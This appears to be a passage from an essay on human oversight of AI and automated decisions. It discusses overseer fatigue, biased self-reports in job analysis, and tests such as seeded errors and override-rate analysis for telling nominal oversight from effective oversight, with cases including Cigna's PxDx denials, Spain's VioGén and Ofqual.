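Some of the paper's evidence is indirect. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from overseeing an agent. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, reports a more relevant result from a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. The survey can't show whether the oversight caused the fatigue, and people in demanding jobs may simply have more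 AI to oversee.

Hallsworth points out that overload and inattention call for almost opposite responses, although both can affect the same person on the same day. Suppose the employee's five agents together ask for permission 60 times an hour, and she needs two minutes to read each request properly. That makes two hours of reading for every hour of work. If the company lets the agents ask only before they make a permanent change, the requests might fall to ten an hour, or 20 minutes of reading. For the other 40 minutes, she is supposed to keep watching while little happens.

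The company could give her other work for those 40 minutes, but when an alert interrupts her, she then has to find out what the agent has been doing. The analyst must add the time this takes to the diagnosis time. If it takes two minutes, she needs seven minutes instead of five to save the customer's record, which is more than the six she has.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies. Developers could, for example, have the overseer record her own judgment before she sees the agent's recommendation. Employers could take steps such as providing breaks, rotating overseers between tasks, and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. They also suggest seeded errors. Uber's second operator and shorter shifts were remedies of the same kind. These suggestions are sensible, but the paper does not test how well they work together.

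One objection they consider is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise while it works. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first part of this reply seems stronger when errors are rare, because an overseer can learn to spot a mistake she sees every day but gets very little practice with one she sees twice a year.

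### Do error lists blame the operator?

A table of an overseer's possible errors could easily be used to blame her. A manager at Uber who read "operator fails to watch the road" might have dismissed the operator and hired another, who would also have worked alone with the same 0.2-second alert. The review article *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* accepts that research on human error has been useful, but concludes that the field must move beyond individual errors to the failure of whole systems.

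People who use SHERPA can reply that they treat the errors as evidence about the design. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber apply it to a vending machine to predict what they call "designer error". Harris and colleagues take the same view of the pilots, 78% of whom had turned the heading knob instead of the speed knob. The cockpit is a better explanation for that than carelessness, and the remedies in the study's sample entry are clearer labels and more space between the controls. Similarly, none of the remedies in the table for the AI agent is for the employee to pay more attention.

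This is a good reply if the analyst can get the design changed. But an employer that buys its software may be unable to move a button, so its remedy column could soon list only training and warnings, which leave the burden on the overseer. A bad design also doesn't excuse everything an overseer does. Uber's operator, for example, chose to stream a show even though she knew about the ban on phones.

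The objection also identifies a gap in the method. SHERPA starts from the steps of one person's task, so a decision to remove the second operator never appears in the table. An analyst can partly fill this gap by applying the same questions to the people who manage the overseers. In Tempe, Uber had 254 vehicle operators and 16 supervisors. If supervisors had been required to watch ten minutes of each operator's video every week, each would have spent about two hours and 40 minutes a week on it. The most obvious error at that step is again an omitted check, and somebody above the supervisors would have had to look for it.

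## Can people in an oversight role be relied on to describe it accurately?

An analyst who lists the errors an overseer might make still has to find out what the overseer does at each step, usually by asking her. The bank's recruiter has reasons to describe her reviews as careful even if she confirms most recommendations within seconds. The bank's policy is that she reviews each one, so if she answered frankly, she could lose her job or be held responsible for wrongful rejections. The bank also benefits if she says her reviews are careful, because real human involvement can exempt its decisions from the rules on automated ones.

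People in an oversight role and their managers can describe it inaccurately without lying. A recruiter who only glances at each CV may sincerely say that she reads them, and her manager may never have watched her work.

People sometimes have an incentive to give the opposite answer. If the recruiter wants a smaller caseload, she may overstate how long a review takes. After a scandal, she may say that nobody gave her time to check anything. An analyst should therefore work out what each person stands to gain from an answer before judging which way it may be biased.

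### Sixteen sources of inaccuracy

*Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis* (Morgeson and Campion, 1997) lists 16 ways descriptions of a job can go wrong. The table sorts them into the paper's four groups and adds an example from the bank for each.

| Group | Sources of inaccuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence | Conformity pressures, extremity shifts, motivation loss | In a meeting, two recruiters go along with a third who says that everyone reads every CV |
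| Self-presentation | Impression management, social desirability, demand effects | A recruiter describes the review that the policy requires |
| Limits on processing information | Information overload, heuristics, categorisation | She remembers a dramatic override and overestimates how often she overrides |
| Biases in processing information | Carelessness, extraneous information, inadequate information, order and contrast effects, halo, leniency and severity, method effects | She ticks every box on a long questionnaire to get it over with |

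Morgeson and Campion drew most of their list from research in other fields, such as group decisions and performance appraisal. The list can therefore help identify where errors may arise, but not how large they are.

For oversight roles, the most worrying sources of inaccuracy are those involving self-presentation. Morgeson and Campion expect people to manage impressions when they are accountable for the information, the facts are ambiguous, the audience has high status, and they would personally gain from making a good impression. A recruiter who describes her reviews to the bank's compliance department meets all four conditions.

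Demand effects, in which people give the answers they think the analyst wants, are easier to overlook because the analyst causes them. If the analyst hands the recruiter a list of tasks based on Article 14 of the AI Act, the recruiter can see which answers would please the bank before saying anything about her work. It would be better to have her describe yesterday's reviews in her own words first.

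Even a recruiter who isn't trying to impress anyone can misjudge how often she does things. People judge frequency partly by how easily they recall examples, so Morgeson and Campion expect them to overestimate unusual tasks and underestimate routine ones. Suppose the recruiter confirms 1,200 recommendations a month and changes three. She will probably remember the three, and could honestly report that changing recommendations is a regular part of her job.

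Conformity creates a different problem, because it makes inaccurate answers look reliable. If three recruiters fill in the questionnaire together while their supervisor is in the room, their answers may match, and the analyst could mistake their agreement for accuracy.

### An experiment with 431 office workers

The best test of self-presentation in job analysis is a field experiment by Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues (2004), *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis*. They surveyed 494 clerical employees of a large public organisation in an American state and analysed the answers of the 431 who worked full-time and had been there over a year.

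The survey covered 12 parts of the job, such as filing and record keeping. Morgeson and colleagues randomly assigned people to rate either tasks or abilities. One group saw statements such as "record phone messages and other routine information", and the other saw the same statements with "ability to" in front. People marked whether each statement was part of their job. If it was, they rated how often it came up, how important it was, and whether a new employee needed it on arrival.

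People endorsed more abilities than tasks in 11 of the 12 parts of the job. The average difference was 0.80 statements per part, or 0.52 standard deviations (d). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the researchers added up each person's ratings, the totals were also higher for abilities, with average effects of 0.42 for frequency, 0.49 for importance and 0.65 for need at entry.

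The survey also contained 14 invented items that nobody should have endorsed. One was checking written materials against "MLA standards", which the organisation did not use. On average, people endorsed 20% of the invented abilities and 9% of the invented tasks (d = 0.65). Morgeson and colleagues don't report how many people endorsed at least one invented item.

An analyst who looked only at average ratings could miss the inflation. Suppose a recruiter endorses three tasks and rates each of them 5. When the same list is presented as abilities, she endorses those three at 5 and adds two marginal ones at 3. Her total rises from 15 to 21, but her average falls from 5.0 to 4.2. The experiment showed this pattern for frequency, with lower average ratings for abilities in 10 of the 12 parts. OPM's procedure averages the nonzero ratings, so it can also hide the inflation.

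Morgeson and colleagues then gave the survey to 36 supervisors and 12 trained job analysts, who had less reason to make the clerks' jobs look impressive. The supervisors and analysts rated abilities and tasks about the same (average d = 0.06). This supports the explanation that the clerks were presenting themselves favourably, although with 48 people the study had only about an even chance of detecting a medium effect. The researchers also left the invented items out of this group's survey because they worried that the supervisors and analysts would react badly to them.

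This result doesn't show that supervisors will rate an oversight role impartially. The clerks' supervisors had nothing obvious to gain from the survey, but the recruiter's supervisor may have told the compliance department that the reviews are thorough. If so, an honest rating would contradict what she told them.

The experiment shows that people answered the two versions differently. Calling that difference "inflation" is an interpretation, because nobody had an independently correct description of the clerks' jobs to check the answers against. But the experiment probably understates the problem for overseers. The organisation told the clerks that it was only updating its job-related exams, which would hardly affect them, and colleagues could easily see much of their work. Overseers have more at stake, and most of their work is reading and judging, which is harder for colleagues to see.

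### Why "competence" is a poor word for a questionnaire

The experiment is relevant to Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires overseers to have the "necessary competence". To show that it complies, a bank might ask its recruiters whether their job requires the ability to identify incorrect recommendations. They would very likely say yes, whether or not they ever identify any.

Broader wording inflated the ratings further. Everyone in the experiment also rated competency statements, each of which combined all the tasks in one part of the job. These statements received higher frequency ratings than the separate abilities (d = 0.53) or the separate tasks (d = 0.37), and somewhat higher importance ratings. A person who does two of the five things in a competency statement can't endorse only those two. *Call Me Old Fashioned*, a Virginia Tech thesis, similarly found that specific ratings matched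 an external job analysis better than holistic ones did.

If the bank relies on inflated ability ratings, it may set its hiring requirements too high. It could then hire a better-qualified recruiter who still confirms recommendations in a few seconds.

People who endorse more ability statements than task statements aren't necessarily exaggerating, because a job may require abilities they seldom use. Morgeson and colleagues reply that they asked only about what the job typically requires. That is a good answer for clerks but a weaker one for overseers, because the recruiter must be able to suspend the system even if she has never done so, and a drill would show whether she can.

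### Claiming tasks that don't exist

Analysts can rarely be sure that an answer is wrong, but they can be when someone claims to perform an invented task, which researchers call a bogus item. In *Assessing the Validity of Job Ratings* (Pine, 1995), 177 correctional officers in an American state rated a list of 68 tasks, five of them invented. Forty-five percent of the officers said they performed tasks that weren't part of the job.

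Pine varied two features of the survey, anonymity and the rating scale. Whether officers answered anonymously or gave their names made no significant difference, so an analyst can't count on a promise of anonymity to produce accurate answers. But officers made more false claims when they rated the time a task took relative to their other tasks than when they reported the actual time. An analyst who studies overseers would therefore do better to ask how many minutes a task takes than to use OPM's relative-time scale.

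Morgeson and Campion describe a similar result from 1986, when Green and Stutzman gave 290 job holders a list of 115 relevant tasks and five irrelevant ones, and 57% reported spending time on tasks they could not have performed. Green and Stutzman suggested that people might have been careless, had trouble reading the statements, or wanted their job to look complex, but their design could not separate these explanations.

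False answers don't always change the results of a job analysis. *Extent, Correlates, and Consequences of Careless and Inattentive Responding*, a dissertation on job analysis surveys, found that careless answers barely changed average ratings and had no effect on the outlines of certification exams. That is plausible for a large survey, where one person's careless answers have little effect on the average. They would have more effect at a bank with ten raters. And if all ten exaggerate for the same reason, their errors shift the average in the same direction, so adding more raters won't cancel them out.

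People are also bad at noticing what a task list leaves out. In another experiment, people in three jobs estimated what percentage of their job each list of tasks covered. The average estimates were in the 80s and 90s for complete lists, and still in the 70s for lists from which the researcher had removed half to two-thirds of the tasks. If a complete list covered 90% of a job and the removed tasks were typical, the correct answers for the shortened lists would have been between 30% and 45%.

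Analysts often finish an interview by asking whether the list is complete, but this experiment suggests that a yes is very weak evidence that it is. If the analyst had forgotten "stop the system", the recruiters would probably have approved the list anyway. Comparing the list with the vendor's instructions and records of past faults is a better way to find omissions.

### How well raters agree

Dierdorff and Wilson (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability*, combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. Reliability is how consistently raters place tasks higher or lower on a rating scale, and it runs from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (perfect consistency). For tasks, reliability averaged 0.77 across different raters and 0.68 when the same person rated more than once. For broader activities, such as supervising others, it averaged 0.61 across different raters and 0.73 for the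 same person.

The 0.77 would mislead a small employer. When Dierdorff and Wilson adjusted the estimates to a list of 100 tasks, the average for tasks was 0.31 with five raters and 0.57 with 25. A bank that surveyed only its three recruiters should therefore expect quite unstable ratings.

With the same adjustment to five raters, reliability was 0.43 for ratings of a task's importance, 0.29 for frequency and 0.23 for time spent. In AI oversight, software can often record frequency and time directly, so the analyst can avoid relying on the two least reliable ratings and use the questionnaire for what software can't measure.

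Inflated ratings also don't show up in reliability figures. If one recruiter rates three tasks 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, their ratings correlate perfectly. They would still correlate perfectly if both recruiters had added two points to every rating to make the job look more demanding.

### When disagreement is real

*Job analysis ratings and criterion-related validity* (Weekley, Labrador and colleagues, 2019) reviews research suggesting that people with the same job title may rate the job differently because they do it differently, so disagreement does not have to mean the data are faulty. Workers reshape their jobs to suit themselves (known as job crafting), and experience changes how they work. Jobs with more autonomy leave more room for these differences.

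Dierdorff and Wilson are less willing to accept disagreement, at least about specific tasks. In their experience, employers are often alarmed to learn that people in the same job describe it inconsistently, because they expect everyone to see the same work.

Both explanations are plausible for overseers, and the analyst has to find out which applies. Suppose one recruiter says she changes recommendations every day and another says she never does. An average of "about weekly" would describe neither. If records from the tracking software match both answers, an applicant's chance of having a mistake corrected depends on who opens the file. That may be the most important finding of the analysis, and an analyst who treated the difference as error and averaged the answers would miss it.

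This is part of a wider dispute about what it means for a job analysis to be accurate. In *Accuracy or consequential validity*, Sanchez and Levine (2000) argue that agreement between raters provides little information of practical value. They would judge a job analysis by its consequences, such as whether it leads to better hiring. In a reply, *Accuracy in job analysis* (2000), Morgeson and Campion accept that there is rarely an unquestionably correct description of a job to compare the data with, but object that good consequences show a description is useful, not that it is accurate. They would instead test the inferences that the task list represents the work, that the KSAOs represent the human capabilities behind it, and that the tasks require those KSAOs.

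Weekley and colleagues checked the accuracy of job analysis ratings against one external standard, how well personality traits predicted job performance. They used 48 studies in which workers took a personality test and supervisors rated their performance. People who knew the jobs had separately rated how important each trait was. If those ratings were accurate, the traits rated most important should have predicted performance best. This tended to be true in three of four job families (correlations of about 0.5), but there was no relationship among sales professionals (−0.02). By this standard, the most accurate ratings came from supervisors and from people who said they knew the job extremely well. But the supervisors had an advantage, because other supervisors, who may value the same traits, had rated the workers' performance.

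Sanchez and Levine's standard works well when an employer uses the analysis for hiring, because a slightly inflated list of abilities does little harm if the people hired turn out to be good. But if the bank shows the description to a regulator as evidence that somebody reviews each recommendation, it matters a great deal whether the description is true. The bank can also establish whether some of the statements are true. For example, it can find out whether the recruiter opened a CV, though nobody can establish exactly how important it is to read one.

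### Checking the answers

Because people tend to describe their own work favorably, overseers' questionnaire answers are weak evidence that oversight takes place. The task list itself is less affected, since even a recruiter who skips a check can usually say what it involves. An analyst can therefore still ask overseers about their work, provided that she asks in the right order and verifies the most important answers.

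The analyst should begin by asking about tasks. *Effects of Descriptor Specificity and Observability on Incumbent Work Analysis Ratings* (Dierdorff and Morgeson, 2009) analysed ratings from 47,137 job holders in more than 300 occupations. Ratings of vague qualities that are hard to observe, such as traits, depended more on the individual rater and were less reliable. The analyst might first ask the recruiter what she did with the last application she reviewed, then how often she does each task, and only then which abilities those tasks require.

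The questionnaire should include some invented tasks. For the bank's recruiters, these might be:

| Invented task | Why nobody at the bank can do it |
|---|---|
| Compare the ranking with the system's stability score, to identify applicants who need a second review | The system has no stability score |
| Check the transcript of the applicant's voice recording, to correct errors before scoring | The bank doesn't collect voice recordings |
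| Approve the vendor's monthly retraining file, to prevent errors after an update | The vendor doesn't send the bank any such file |

Items that describe impossible tasks are harder to write than they look. "Record each changed recommendation in the override log" would be a bad item because a recruiter could honestly take "the override log" to mean the tracking software. The technician who maintains the system should confirm that each task is impossible.

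The analyst also shouldn't accuse anyone because of one tick. If a careful person has a 5% chance of ticking each invented task by mistake, about 14% of careful people will tick at least one of the three (1 − 0.95³). Several ticks from one recruiter, or the same tick from most recruiters, would be a better reason to distrust the questionnaire.

Including invented tasks also won't reveal the most important lie, which is falsely claiming to do a real task that the job requires. A recruiter who never reads CVs knows that the bank expects her to read them, so she could reject all three invented tasks and still say that she reads CVs.

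To catch this, the analyst needs sources with different interests. Other people can confirm some of the recruiter's tasks. The hiring manager knows how many borderline applications the recruiter referred last month, and the technician knows how many errors she reported. Former recruiters may speak more freely than current ones. Morgeson and Campion recommend relying on analysts when job holders or supervisors have strong motives to distort their accounts. That helps only if the analyst is independent, and an analyst hired by the bank to prove compliance also has a motive to distort.

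Logs are the most useful check on tasks that nobody else sees. Suppose the recruiter says she always reads the CV before she opens the recommendation. The log for one day shows that she confirmed 60 recommendations. She opened the CV first in nine cases, afterwards in six, and never in the other 45, so she did the task as she described it in at most 15% of cases.

The analyst should show the recruiter these figures before drawing a conclusion, because she may read CVs on paper, or the software may display part of the CV on the recommendation screen without recording it. Telling recruiters in advance that the analyst will compare their answers with other sources is also fair, and Morgeson and Campion expect such a warning to reduce exaggeration. But recruiters may then start opening every CV without reading it, so the analyst should use logs from before the warning.

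Even an accurate log can't show whether the recruiter would have noticed a wrong figure in the CVs she opened. To find out, the bank has to give her some applications with known errors.

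## How can a nominal oversight role be told from an effective one?

The bank could give the recruiter applications with known errors and count how many she catches. But it may not need this experiment to find out that her role is nominal. A job analysis will show if she has no time to read CVs or no power to change a rejection.

Outsiders usually see only the oversight procedure. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) points out that the AI Act calls for a person who can override the system, but a regulator can observe only that an employer has assigned and trained someone. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, considers this a poor proxy for the ability to override. He cites a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee injuries from scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Checking the clinicians' qualifications would not have revealed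 this bias.

The table sets out five tests that go beyond procedure.

| Test | Question | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Does she have as long as a careful review takes? | She can't review every case carefully | Whether she uses the time | Job analysis |
| Information | Could anyone find the error from what she sees? | No reviewer could catch that kind of error | Whether she looks | Job analysis, with trial cases |
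| Authority | If she rejects an output, does the decision change? | Her judgment has no effect | Whether her judgment is good | Job analysis, with a drill |
| Detection | How many known errors does she catch, and how many correct outputs does she reject? | She can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones | Whether real errors are as easy to find | Experiment |
| Outcomes | Does less harm occur with her than without her? | Her role is nominal, or worse | Why it works | Experiment or independent audit |

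An analyst can do the first three while studying the job, but the other two require knowing the right answers. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends regular external audits of both the system and the people overseeing it, including how far those people rely on its outputs uncritically.

### Time, information and authority

Suppose the bank moves two of its three recruiters to other work and leaves one with 240 recommendations a day. She still has 360 minutes a day for reviews, or 1.5 minutes each, but a careful review takes 6 minutes. She can therefore review only 60 properly, a quarter of the total. However conscientious she is, she can't usefully review every recommendation, as the bank's policy requires. Nuclear regulators compare the time available with the time required in much the same way.

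She may still make a difference, because she can choose how to spend the 360 minutes. Suppose a careful review catches 80% of errors and a hurried one catches 40%. If she hurries through all 240 recommendations, she catches 40% of the errors. If she picks 60 at random and carefully reviews only those, she catches 20%. But if the system reports how confident it is, and the 60 least confident recommendations contain 60% of the errors, she can catch 48% by carefully reviewing only those.

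EDPS also suggests closer scrutiny of risky or low-confidence cases, but warns that errors may go unnoticed in cases nobody selects. At the bank, 180 applicants a day would receive a decision that no human had reviewed, so the bank would have to stop claiming that a human reviews every decision.

The information test is whether evidence of an error reaches the overseer at all. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues, which can fail because the interface presents them badly or too briefly. The analyst could give an experienced recruiter ten applications with known errors and unlimited time, but only the system's summaries. If she finds three errors, and nine once she also has the CVs, then six of the ten can't be found from the summaries alone. The tenth may need information that the bank doesn't have. A good result wouldn't show that recruiters open the CVs in practice.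 The analyst needs the logs to check that.

Authority is the easiest of the three to overstate on paper. Bauer reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. The analyst can trace the recruiter's last 20 overrides to see what happened to each applicant. If hiring managers restored the original recommendation in 15 of them, the recruiter has much less authority than the policy gives her. If she has never overridden anything, the analyst can send a fictional applicant through the system and ask the recruiter to change the result.

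This failure is more serious than a shortage of time, because a recruiter with too little time still catches some errors, while one whose overrides never take effect can't correct any. If the bank finds this failure, it doesn't need to pay for an experiment to measure her skill.

### Fifty seeded errors

If the role passes the authority test, the bank can measure how well the recruiter detects wrong recommendations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's task as a signal detection problem. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious to the recruiter on average, but some look fine, and some correct ones look odd. She overrides those that look suspicious enough to exceed her threshold.

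A recruiter who reviews an AI's recommendations for a bank can catch more errors either by getting better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones (her sensitivity) or by overriding more readily (her response bias). The bank can't tell which has happened unless it also counts the correct recommendations she overrides.

Suppose the bank places 50 seeded errors among her cases and she catches 20, a hit rate of 0.40. With so few errors the figure is rough, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.54. An independent recruiter then checks 200 recommendations that turn out to be correct, and finds that she overrode ten of them. Her false-alarm rate is 5%, with an interval from about 3% to 9%. The usual measure of sensitivity is

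d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. For the recruiter, d′ = −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39.

A d′ of 0 would mean that she can't tell wrong from correct recommendations at all. With 1.39, if the bank showed her one of each side by side, she would pick out the wrong one about 84% of the time. She has real skill, then, even though she misses most of the errors. (The formula assumes that suspicion varies normally, and by the same amount, for wrong and correct recommendations.)

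The bank can also use seeded errors to find out why she misses so many. Langer and colleagues, in their paper on compliance testing, suggest comparing different designs for the same oversight task. The bank could repeat the test with six minutes per case. If she now catches 35 of 50 with the same false-alarm rate, her d′ rises to 2.17, and the caseload was the problem. If she still catches 20, more time won't help, and the bank should look at her training or what she sees on the screen.

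The result depends heavily on which errors the bank chooses. If it seeds only garbled summaries, which the recruiter notices easily, she will score well but keep missing wrong numbers in fluent summaries. Cognitive task analysis can suggest which errors to seed.

### What an override rate can show

Many organisations already record how often their overseers override the system, but this figure can't replace an experiment because it doesn't show how many of the overrides are right. Suppose 2% of the system's recommendations are wrong, or 20 in every 1,000. The recruiter catches 8 of these errors and also overrides 49 of the 980 correct recommendations. Her override rate is 5.7%, but only 14% of her overrides are right.

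The table compares her with three other reviewers of the same 1,000 recommendations.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct recommendations overridden | Override rate | Overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter | 8 | 49 | 5.7% | 14% |
| A colleague with the same d′ who is more suspicious | 14 | 189 | 20.3% | 7% |
| Someone who overrides 57 at random | 1 | 56 | 5.7% | 2% |
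| Someone who confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |

An auditor who knew only the override rate couldn't tell the recruiter from someone who chooses at random. The auditor might also prefer the suspicious colleague because she catches 70% of errors, even though she is no better at recognising them.

A low override rate doesn't prove that oversight is nominal either. Someone who confirms every recommendation leaves 20 wrong decisions, while the recruiter leaves 12 and adds 49 of her own, for a total of 61. If missing an error and overriding a correct recommendation did equal harm, a recruiter with her sensitivity should override fewer than one recommendation in 1,000, because errors are so rare that even a recommendation that looks very suspicious is usually correct.

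Setting a target override rate would therefore be a mistake. If the bank required overrides in at least 5% of cases, a recruiter could comply without reading anything. The rate is more useful for deciding when to investigate. If it falls from 5.7% to 1% in the month after the caseload doubles, and the system hasn't changed, the recruiter has probably stopped checking.

### Threat images in airport screening

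Airport security staff already work with seeded errors. In a technique called threat image projection, software inserts a fictional threat, such as a gun, into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The EDPS recommends the technique to keep overseers attentive. The images appear at unpredictable intervals, and the screener has to respond and learns at once whether she found or missed the threat. Her employer also gets performance data it can use to plan her training.

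EDPS describes these benefits but no side effects, and several seem likely. Seeding makes threats less rare and so easier to detect. A screener who expects projected guns may become more suspicious, so she finds more threats but also stops more harmless bags, which lengthens the queue. Her score may overstate how well she would do on a day without projections.

The bank would have the same problem. Adding all 50 seeded errors to 1,000 recommendations would raise the share of wrong ones from 2% to 6.7%. Spreading them over 5,000 would raise it only to about 3%, but the test would take 21 working days at 240 recommendations a day.

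Screeners might also learn to recognise the projections, especially if the software has a small collection of images, and so get better at spotting tests without getting better at spotting real threats. More dangerously, a screener who has found hundreds of projected guns and never a real one might assume that the next gun is a projection too. The airport can reduce this risk by requiring the same response to every threat until the software confirms that it inserted the image.

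If the bank seeded an error in a real applicant's summary and the recruiter missed it, the applicant might lose an interview. So the bank should use fictional applicants, vary them so that they don't all come from the same invented employer, and remove them before they reach a hiring manager.

### The difference made to outcomes

Seeded errors can show how many errors the recruiter catches, but not how much harm she prevents. To measure that, the bank could send a random half of the recommendations to her, put the other half into effect without review, and compare the results. Suppose her review lowers the share of recommendations that take effect with an error from 2.0% to 1.2%. The bank would need about 3,900 recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Someone would then have to determine the right answer for all 7,800, which would take 780 hours at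 six minutes each. Half the applicants would also go without the review that the bank had promised them.

The bank can measure the recruiter's effect with less work if the system records each recommendation before she sees it. The bank then knows what would have happened without her, and her direct effect is limited to the cases she changed. A panel could review the 57 overrides in each 1,000 recommendations without knowing which of the two decisions came from the software. At six minutes each, this would take one person less than six hours. To estimate how many errors she missed, the panel would also need to review a random sample of the recommendations she confirmed.

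The panel would find that she improved 8 decisions by catching errors and made 49 worse through wrongful overrides. Whether her oversight is effective depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If mistakes of the same kind are equally harmful, her oversight is effective only if each error she caught would have done more than about six times as much harm as a wrongful override.

In hiring, a recruiter who makes more wrongful overrides than she catches errors might still do more good than harm. Suppose the eight errors she caught were all wrongful rejections, and that 45 of her 49 wrongful overrides put an unqualified applicant on the shortlist while the other four rejected a qualified one. She then saved eight qualified applicants and lost four, and the hiring manager spent less than four hours reading 45 extra CVs at five minutes each. That seems a reasonable trade-off. If 20 of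 the 49 overrides had rejected qualified applicants, the recruiter would have done more harm than good.

The panel can't detect every effect. A hiring manager who knows that someone has reviewed the shortlist may read it less carefully, and the vendor may fix errors that the recruiter reports. A randomised experiment could measure some of these effects, and may be worth the cost for a vendor whose customers together review hundreds of thousands of recommendations. Sterz and colleagues note that operators have identified errors in some settings, but training and confidence scores have had inconsistent effects on people's ability to oversee systems. A result from one bank may therefore not hold at another.

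### Cigna's medical directors

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna's PxDx system compares each claim with a list of the procedures it accepts for each diagnosis. When a claim doesn't match the list, a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, signs the denial. PxDx uses a matching rule, not machine learning, but the directors had the same role as people who review AI decisions.

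According to the company documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's lawyers call that average inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in a lawsuit over PxDx. But the time test doesn't depend on it, because an internal scorecard showed that one director had rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

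Former employees told ProPublica that directors did not look at patient records, and one described clicking through 50 denials in ten seconds. Cigna's lawyers, however, say that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. From those details, a doctor could notice that the software had applied the wrong policy, but probably not that a patient had an unusual reason for needing the test. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill for one patient's blood test because it considered the test unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. An outside doctor who read his medical record overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

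Cigna's directors had formal authority to approve or deny each claim. Cigna also sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. To find out whether the authority was real, an analyst would ask how many proposed denials each director had rejected, and how taking the time to read claims affected a director's scorecard.

Appeals can't replace the detection and outcome tests. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never be reexamined, and people who appeal may well have stronger cases or more persistence than those who don't. An auditor would need to check a random sample of all the denials against the medical records.

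Cigna's best defence is that its coverage policies already reflect the medical evidence, so a director needs little time to confirm a mismatch. If so, the person who edits the list has far more influence than the director who signs the letters. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Officials estimated this would lead to more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added it. An analyst looking for the job where medical judgment could prevent harm should study that decision.

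Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to proceed. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not read this promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot oversee the algorithm.

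The word "allegedly" matters because a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true. The judge also dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits and found that three of the six plaintiffs had not been through PxDx review. No court has yet decided what Cigna's directors did. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August, refers to a trial date of 30 November 2027 and a second PxDx class action in Connecticut.

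California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying care as medically unnecessary and requires a licensed physician or other competent health professional to make that decision. The law sets no minimum time for the decision, so an insurer could still formally comply by having the professional sign very quickly.

### Police officers in Spain and an exam regulator in England

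Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. EDPS reports that officers followed the algorithm's recommendation in 95% of cases, according to an external audit. Their override rate was about 5%, which is close to the recruiter's and ambiguous in the same way. If the algorithm is wrong in 5% of cases and officers change exactly those, they correct every error. If they change 5% at random, the review gives almost no protection to the women whose risk the algorithm underestimates.

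Outcomes are hard to interpret here too. Suppose an officer raises a woman's risk rating, the police protect her, and nobody attacks her. The records will make the higher rating look wrong, although the protection may have prevented an attack. An auditor would do better to have experienced officers reassess a sample of cases, using only what was known at the time and without seeing the algorithm's rating. Seeded cases would also work, provided that they were fictional and did not divert police protection from real victims.

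In 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but EDPS says the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. However expert its members were, the group failed the authority test because Ofqual was free to ignore their advice. An analyst could have established this from the group's terms of reference before any student received a grade.

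### Keeping a role for accountability or appeal

Some people would object that catching errors isn't the only reason to have an overseer. In a 2023 paper summarised by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify eight roles that a human in the loop may play, only one of which is improving the system's accuracy. A rejected applicant may want someone to answer for the decision, or to listen to something that isn't in the CV. On this view, the bank could have good reason to keep a recruiter who catches only a few errors.

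This is true, but those purposes can be tested too. If the recruiter is there to answer for decisions, the bank can pick ten rejections and ask her to explain them. If she is there to hear appeals, it can count how many decisions she changes after hearing new facts. A person who spends 1.5 minutes on a case, or 1.2 seconds, will probably do badly on both tests. Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's signature, but a doctor who never opened a file can't explain it.

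Holding the recruiter accountable for a wrongful rejection could also be unfair, because with 240 cases a day she is poorly placed to prevent one. EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

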